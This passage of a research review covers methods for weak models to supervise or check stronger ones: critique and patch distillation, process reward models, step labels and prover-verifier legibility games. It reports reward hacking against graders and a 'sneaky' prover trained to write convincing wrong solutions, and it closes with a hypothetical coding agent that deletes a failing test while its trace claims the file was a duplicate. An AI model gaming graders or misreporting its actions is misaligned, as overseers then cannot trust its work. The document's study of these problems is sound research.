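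The gain was much larger on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. With 16 attempts, Phi-4 alone solved 77.8% of the tasks, compared with 90.8% when it had critiques from a smaller Phi-4 model. But it solved 88.0% when the researchers reused a critique that, where possible, had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Much of the gain may come from having a second try. A control in which the strong model revises without any critique would show how much.

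Jin and colleagues use on-policy self-distillation to make the improvement permanent, giving the critique only to the teacher. They use a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a second check for relevance.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 129 science questions from GPQA, with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On 121 other questions, its average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last epoch. The peak is probably an overestimate, because it was identified on the same 121 questions.

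The training results don't establish that the critique's content matters, though it is meant to be a diagnosis. In ordinary self-distillation, a solution to the wrong problem sometimes worked as well as a solution to the right one. Training with critiques of other problems would test whether the same is true here.

### Interrupting a trace with sixteen tokens

*Woodpecker Distillation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak model to find recoverable mistakes in a strong model's reasoning. The strong model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, writes a trace. A program cuts it after about 100, 200 or 400 tokens, and the weaker Gemma-3-4B writes 16 "patches" of up to 16 tokens at each cut. The strong model continues from every patch, and a verifier checks the final answers.

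Training uses only the cuts where some patches lead to right answers and others to wrong ones. Let *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ be the strong model's average next-token probabilities after helpful and unhelpful patches, and *p*⁰ its probabilities with no patch. The target for each token *v* is

$$q(v) \propto p^0(v)\,\exp\big(\eta\,[\log p^+(v) - \log p^-(v)]\big)$$

with a cap on the difference in brackets. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 without a patch, 0.4 after helpful patches and 0.2 after unhelpful ones. If all other tokens are treated as one and η is 2, as in the experiments, the token's weight is 0.2 × 2² = 0.8. The weight of the rest is 0.8 × (0.6/0.8)² = 0.45. The target for the token is 0.8/1.25, or 0.64. The student learns this target from the original trace and never sees a patch.

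| Method | Average on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Strong model, no training | 53.4% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct traces | 53.8% |
| Patches from Gemma-3-4B | 54.8% |
| Patches from the strong model itself | 53.4% |
| Patches from Gemma-3-4B, helpful ones only | 22.1% |

The gain over fine-tuning on correct traces is small, about 18 problems out of 1,763. But a second run with Gemma reached 54.7%, and patches from Mistral-7B, a model from another family, gave 54.6%. Patches from the strong model itself brought no gain, so another model's text seems to help, possibly because it is different rather than because it is weak.

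The program sets the cuts in advance, and the verifier determines which patches help. The weak model doesn't locate the mistake, although the paper's subtitle says that weak models diagnose bugs. The weak model's text changes what the strong model writes next, and the strong model learns from the contrast between successes and failures.

### Taking turns

*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a weak model, the teacher, to reason usefully alongside another model. During training, the teacher and a frozen copy of itself take turns extending a reasoning trace, and the copy writes the final answer. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers but updates only the teacher. A stronger model then replaces the frozen copy, with no further training. Because the models exchange only text, they can come from different families.

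The tests covered mathematics, logic questions and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on grids. Inkling is an open-weight model from the company Thinking Machines Lab. The ARC figures below come from an early stage of training:

| Student and task | Alone | With untrained weak teacher | With trained weak teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 96.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 81.2% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
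| Inkling-Small, ARC-AGI-2 | 60.4% | 60.4% | 70.8% |
| Inkling, ARC-AGI-2 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 76.0% |

Working with an ordinary weak partner made the stronger students worse, and training the partner mostly just reversed that loss. With the trained partner, the students solved two more logic questions out of 128 and one more puzzle out of 96 than they did alone. Inkling's best score rose from 78.1% to 81.6% with a later version of the teacher.

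The same teacher also raised the scores of two models from other companies, Kimi-K2.6 by 11.5 points and Nemotron 3 Ultra by 5.2 or 17.7 points, depending on its thinking mode. Some of the gain may come from finishing more answers, because the alternating procedure forces an answer when the reasoning reaches its length limit, while the student working alone had to end its reasoning on its own. Taking turns also increased the cost for Kimi by an estimated 21%.

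The printed examples show that a useful contribution may contain very little. On a problem about an octagon inside a square, Qwen3-4B alone gave an area of 526.5. In the shared trace, the teacher wrote that the octagon might be "formed by cutting each corner", and the student then subtracted four triangles from the square and got the right answer, 729 − 162 = 567. A weak partner can also mislead. In a programming task, the teacher supplied a list of number words shifted by one place, and the student's final program printed "eighty-nine" for 99. Liang and colleagues selected these cases and caution that the examples don't prove what any single passage caused.

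### Known answers and human errors

Researchers want these methods for problems that nobody can check, but they test them on problems with known answers. The four methods from 2026 also use known answers in training:

| Method | Role of known answers in training |
|---|---|
| *Trust Functions* | Teach the filter which weak answers are right |
| *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* | Decide which critiques to keep |
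| *Woodpecker Distillation* | Separate helpful patches from unhelpful ones |
| *Allspark* | Reward the weak teacher |

A developer with a reliable checker could use it to train the strong model directly, so a weak model's help is useful only if it adds to what that training achieves. Woodpecker Distillation scores one point higher than one form of direct training, fine-tuning on correct traces, but its main comparisons don't include reinforcement learning.

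Uzunoğlu and colleagues reply that a filter can learn from easy problems, where answers are plentiful, and then be used on hard ones, where they are scarce. Their mathematics results support this, although the filter became less reliable when the type of task changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits subjects where answers can be checked automatically. Jin and colleagues aim at settings where reliable labels may not exist, but their filter requires a correctness check. Yang and colleagues come closest to the intended situation because their student model trains on problems without answers. Their gains were smallest on the hardest of these problems.

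The weak supervisors' mistakes may also differ from human ones. Burns and colleagues point out that future models trained on human text will probably be good at predicting what people think, and may copy human errors more easily than today's models copy small networks' errors. Pretraining data also contains human-level work on most of the test tasks, which could make the ability to do them unusually easy to bring out.

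On the first point, they tested different kinds of artificial errors. Errors that were easier to imitate led to worse generalization, although the confidence term could still help. This makes the concern about human errors more serious, because those errors may be easy to imitate. On the second point, they report an experiment with image models in which the student had never seen a classification label and still did much better than its weak supervisor. They describe their methods as proofs of concept and suggest a more direct test, in which children at about third-grade level supervise the strongest models.

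## Can one model check another's reasoning step by step?

A step-by-step checker can show where an argument first goes wrong, which a comparison with the answer key can't. Training such a checker requires labels for individual steps, and the usual automatic labels disagree with people's labels more than a third of the time. The checker must also be able to follow the trace. In a comparison of twelve open models, the most accurate one ranked eleventh in how much its traces helped weaker models. Training can make solutions easier to check, but often makes them less accurate.

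### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a process reward model on human labels to estimate the probability that each step of a solution is correct. Annotators marked the steps of a model's solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. It is unclear what would make a later step correct if it builds on an error. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

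The annotators mostly saw solutions that the current grader rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the grader must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation with machine-made labels, choosing solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

The score for a whole solution is the product of its step probabilities. Four steps with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.95 give 0.36, so one doubtful step lowers the score of the whole solution. Length also lowers the score, because twenty steps at 0.98 each give 0.67.

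A grader trained on step labels chose the highest-scoring of many attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, and its choices were correct for 78.2% of them. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices from 100 attempts were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two graders had different training data, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favoured step labels. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues on school mathematics found little difference in final performance, so the advantage of step labels may depend on how difficult the problems are.

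### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. A model continues the solution several times from the end of a step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the right answer. With *K* continuations ending in answers *a*ₖ, and a correct answer *a*\*, there are two common labels:

$$\hat y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*) \qquad\qquad \hat y_{\text{hard}} = \max_k\, \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*)$$

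If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. If only one succeeds, the soft label drops to 0.125 but the hard label is still 1.

These Monte Carlo labels measure how well the solver does from that point on, which can differ from whether the step is right. Suppose a solution to the pencil problem says "3 × 4 = 15". If the solver corrects this to 12 in 6 of 8 continuations, the false step scores 0.75. A correct step can also score 0, if it leads to a calculation that the solver can't finish in any of the eight continuations.

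Hard labels, which count a step as correct if any continuation from it succeeds, are especially sensitive to rare successes. If the solver recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight continuations will succeed and the step will be labelled correct. If the solver succeeds from a correct step only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight will fail and the step will be labelled wrong. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps with a positive label but very few successful continuations act like mislabelled examples in training, because those few successes tend to be incidental.

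*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Bigger models didn't help. The one with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1% agreement, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%.

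### Repairing the labels

Their January 2026 paper offers two remedies. In the first, another model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step being judged. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

The first remedy can't correct the labels of right steps from which the solver failed to finish the problem, so the second remedy uses the grader. After a first round of training, the grader scores every step again. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts over. This could entrench the grader's mistakes. Xie and colleagues argue that a large disagreement usually points to a bad label, because little noise remains after the first remedy. That seems optimistic, since about three labels in ten still differ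 from human judgement, but the method did produce better graders.

ProcessBench tests graders on model-written solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks. People have marked the first error in each solution or confirmed that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often a grader finds the first error in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts a correct one. On the easiest set, Math-Shepherd's published grader accepted 91.7% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 32.4% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 47.9. Training labels that often mark wrong steps as correct would produce this kind of leniency.

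| Labels for a 7-billion-parameter grader | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy when choosing among 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| With the first remedy | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| With both remedies | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Despite the 27-point improvement in F1, the best grader's score in the last column is almost the same as the 75.8% from a simple majority vote. Choosing with the grader trained on raw labels was worse than not choosing at all, since the model that wrote the attempts scored 72.7% with a single answer, generated by always taking its most likely token.

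### Doing without step labels

If automatic step labels are this poor, a developer might do better without them. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (June 2026), Jia, Fang and colleagues trained a grader using only whether each solution's final answer was right. After each step *t*, the grader estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the solution so far contains an error. Training then has to combine these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution.

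Taking the maximum seems natural, since a single error spoils an argument. But the last estimate already covers the whole solution, and a grader trained this way soon gave values near zero until the final step. Jia and colleagues use a weighted average instead:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_t p_t \exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\sum_t \exp(p_t/\alpha)}$$

Each estimate has a weight proportional to exp(*p*ₜ/α), so higher estimates count for more. With α = 0.2 and estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the weights are about 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96, and the prediction is 0.87. The suspicious step receives most of the training signal, but the earlier steps still receive some.

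This grader averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for one trained on Monte Carlo step labels with the same solutions and base model. Jia and colleagues chose α using one of the four problem sets, but their grader also scored higher on the other three.

Final answers are noisy labels too, because a flawed argument can end in the right answer. To measure the damage, they took 30,000 solutions with human labels and replaced some of the correct ones with flawed solutions that they still labelled correct:

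| Share of correct solutions replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on ProcessBench | 64.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 62.0 |

A loss of 2.4 points at the highest noise level is small, but real noise can exceed that level. Ding and colleagues found flaws in up to 40% of solutions with correct answers. Real errors may also share a pattern that a grader could learn, and this experiment doesn't show how such a systematic bias would affect the grader.

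Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, had dropped the answer key as well in May. They insert a "+" or "−" after each step and read off the probability that an ordinary language model gives to each mark. The score for a first error at step *j* is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

Suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after three steps. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.1, at step 2 it is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and at step 3 it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.11. The remaining 0.16 is the probability of no error. The most likely outcome is therefore that the first error is at step 2.

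The model scores a batch of solutions in one long prompt, each marked with a proposed error position, so that earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. A grader then learns by reinforcement learning to propose the error positions with the highest joint score. The method needed a correction because the joint score could be misleadingly high when every solution in the batch had the same proposed error position. The original 14-billion-parameter model averaged 37.2 on ProcessBench when judging solutions separately, while the trained grader averaged 48.4. Training used no information from outside the model, so the gain must come from better use of the model's existing judgement.

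### Better at finding errors, no better at choosing answers

Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a copy of their grader on human labels. When choosing among eight attempts at each problem on three mathematics benchmarks, the copy averaged 60.0% accuracy and the unsupervised grader 60.1%. Eight published graders scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. A perfect grader would have scored 69.1%, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right. Because the graders' scores are so close, this test is weak evidence that labels are unnecessary.

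The differences were larger when the graders supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. A model in training can learn to write text that a grader scores highly without reasoning any better, which researchers call reward hacking. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations with the grader trained on human labels, but ran to the end with the unsupervised grader. A smaller model gained about four points more with the unsupervised grader than with rewards based only on checking its answers. Another model learned to exploit both graders, and the reason for the difference is still unclear.

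*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes this weakness to process reward models being learned. Such a model predicts whether a step is right, while a program such as the iGSM checker can test a stated condition. To bring some of this rigour to prose, *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and uses the result to label the original step.

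The translation into Lean introduces its own errors. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*ᵐ − *y*ᵐ, but the Lean version refers to the theorem in a form that the software library doesn't accept, so the step gets an "incorrect" label. *LeanPRM* also marks the first unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. The team suspects that this difference explains most of its grader's shortfall on ProcessBench but hasn't tested this directly.

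Correct steps are harder to define outside mathematics. Jia and colleagues trained a grader on full step labels for questions from 14 subjects, including law and psychology. It found the first error in 77.1% of flawed solutions but accepted only 36.4% of sound ones. *PRO-Step* (2026) examined labels for models that search for documents before answering. It measured agreement between the labelling model and a frontier model using kappa, which is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, and the labellers had to judge whether each one added something "new" and "useful", which is partly subjective.

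### Can a weaker model follow the trace?

A checker may also fail because it can't follow a correct argument. Roytburg and colleagues studied this with 84,396 traces from twelve open models, covering MATH, GPQA and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school admissions test. Their main readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. As described earlier, the reader tries to finish a problem from openings of a trace, each three sentences longer than the last. It can add up to 1,024 tokens. The experiment uses only problems that all twelve models had solved.

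Transfer utility is the readers' accuracy averaged over the whole length of the trace:

$$\text{TU} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mu(x), \qquad X = \{2\%, 4\%, \dots, 100\%\}$$

where μ(*x*) is the average accuracy after the first *x* of the trace. Using four points for simplicity, accuracies of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 give a transfer utility of 0.55. A trace that leaves the decisive work to the end might give 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, or 0.33. (Sufficiency, described earlier, tests the whole trace instead.)

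The table shows eight of the twelve models, with 1 as the best rank:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy rank | Transfer rank | Brevity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 11 | 4 | 9 |
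| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and −0.37 after adjusting for length. They give a 95% confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36, which is far too narrow for a sample of twelve models. The twelve models' overall ranks give a correlation of only about −0.17. The evidence that GPT-OSS-120B's traces are hard for weak models to use is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a general trade-off.

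Kimi-K2-Thinking is the clearest exception, with the third-highest accuracy and the highest transfer utility. Its traces are long and repetitive, and longer traces generally transferred better. But length doesn't explain everything, because the rankings stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for it. The rankings also stayed fairly similar when they counted only openings that didn't yet contain the answer.

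### When followable traces are easier to check

Continuing a correct trace is a different task from checking one that may be wrong, so the researchers also had weak models read complete traces and judge whether the reasoning was correct. Some of the wrong traces contained the models' own errors. In others, Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted a mistake and carried it through to the answer.

On MATH, transfer utility predicted how well Phi-3-Mini did this. The correlation with precision, the share of flagged traces that really were wrong, was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On natural errors, Phi-3-Mini's F1 score was 0.80 for Kimi's traces and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's. (F1 here combines precision with the share of wrong traces that the checker caught.)

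When checking reasoning on MATH problems, Phi-3-Mini had a balanced accuracy of 79% for natural errors and 87% for inserted ones, although it solved only 21% of the problems when working alone. This suggests that checking can be much easier than solving. But the larger OLMo-3-7B also solved 21% alone, so the solving test may understate what these models can do.

A checker still needs some ability of its own. Llama-3.2-1B did no better than chance on MATH. On the LSAT puzzles with inserted errors, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms on traces with higher transfer utility, but it didn't catch more of the errors. On GPQA, every checker was close to chance, and transfer utility predicted nothing once trace length was taken into account. A graduate-level chemistry argument may depend on a fact the checker doesn't know and can't verify, however clearly the argument is written.

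These are correlations, and nobody has shown that raising a model's transfer utility would make its errors easier to catch. Existing graders don't reward transfer utility either. On problems that all twelve models had solved, scores from a widely used process reward model had almost no correlation with it.

### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained directly for legibility. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

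Their alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. Each round works as follows:

1. The verifier trains to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for convincing solutions with wrong answers.
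3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original parameters.

The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to deceive it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game reaches an equilibrium exactly when both properties hold, but this result is not guaranteed to hold for real networks.

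Over several rounds, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people could judge its solutions about as well as those of the original model. But the game also trained the sneaky prover to write persuasive wrong solutions. People found its later errors harder to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

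The game worked when pretraining the verifier had taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used to pretrain the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover of similar size can predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

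The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers, by roughly 60% to 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids most of it by training one model to solve problems and a second, the "translator", to rewrite each solution for the verifier while keeping its answer. A sneaky translator again supplies convincing wrong solutions.

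With Llama-2-7B, the solver got 57.0% of school mathematics problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions had the right answer. The ordinary game reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that its prover couldn't reason before writing the proof, which may explain part of the gap. Solutions became shorter and more structured during training, but they didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

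### A sound argument and the real reason

Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" when its answer matches the solver's. But the answers can match even if the solver guessed and the translator wrote a good argument for the guess. Kirchner and colleagues accept that a model's written argument can differ from its actual computation, and describe legibility as letting a reader verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it".

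For a mathematical proof, nothing more is needed. If every step follows, the theorem is true, however the model came to write those steps.

A checker can't establish why a model acted just by verifying the facts in its trace. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file and its trace says that the file was a duplicate. A checker can confirm that the two files match and that the user had asked the agent to delete duplicates. Both could be true even if the agent deleted the file because it contained a test that the agent's code kept failing. To find out, a researcher would have to change the situation, for example by making the two files differ and seeing whether the agent still deletes the one with the test.
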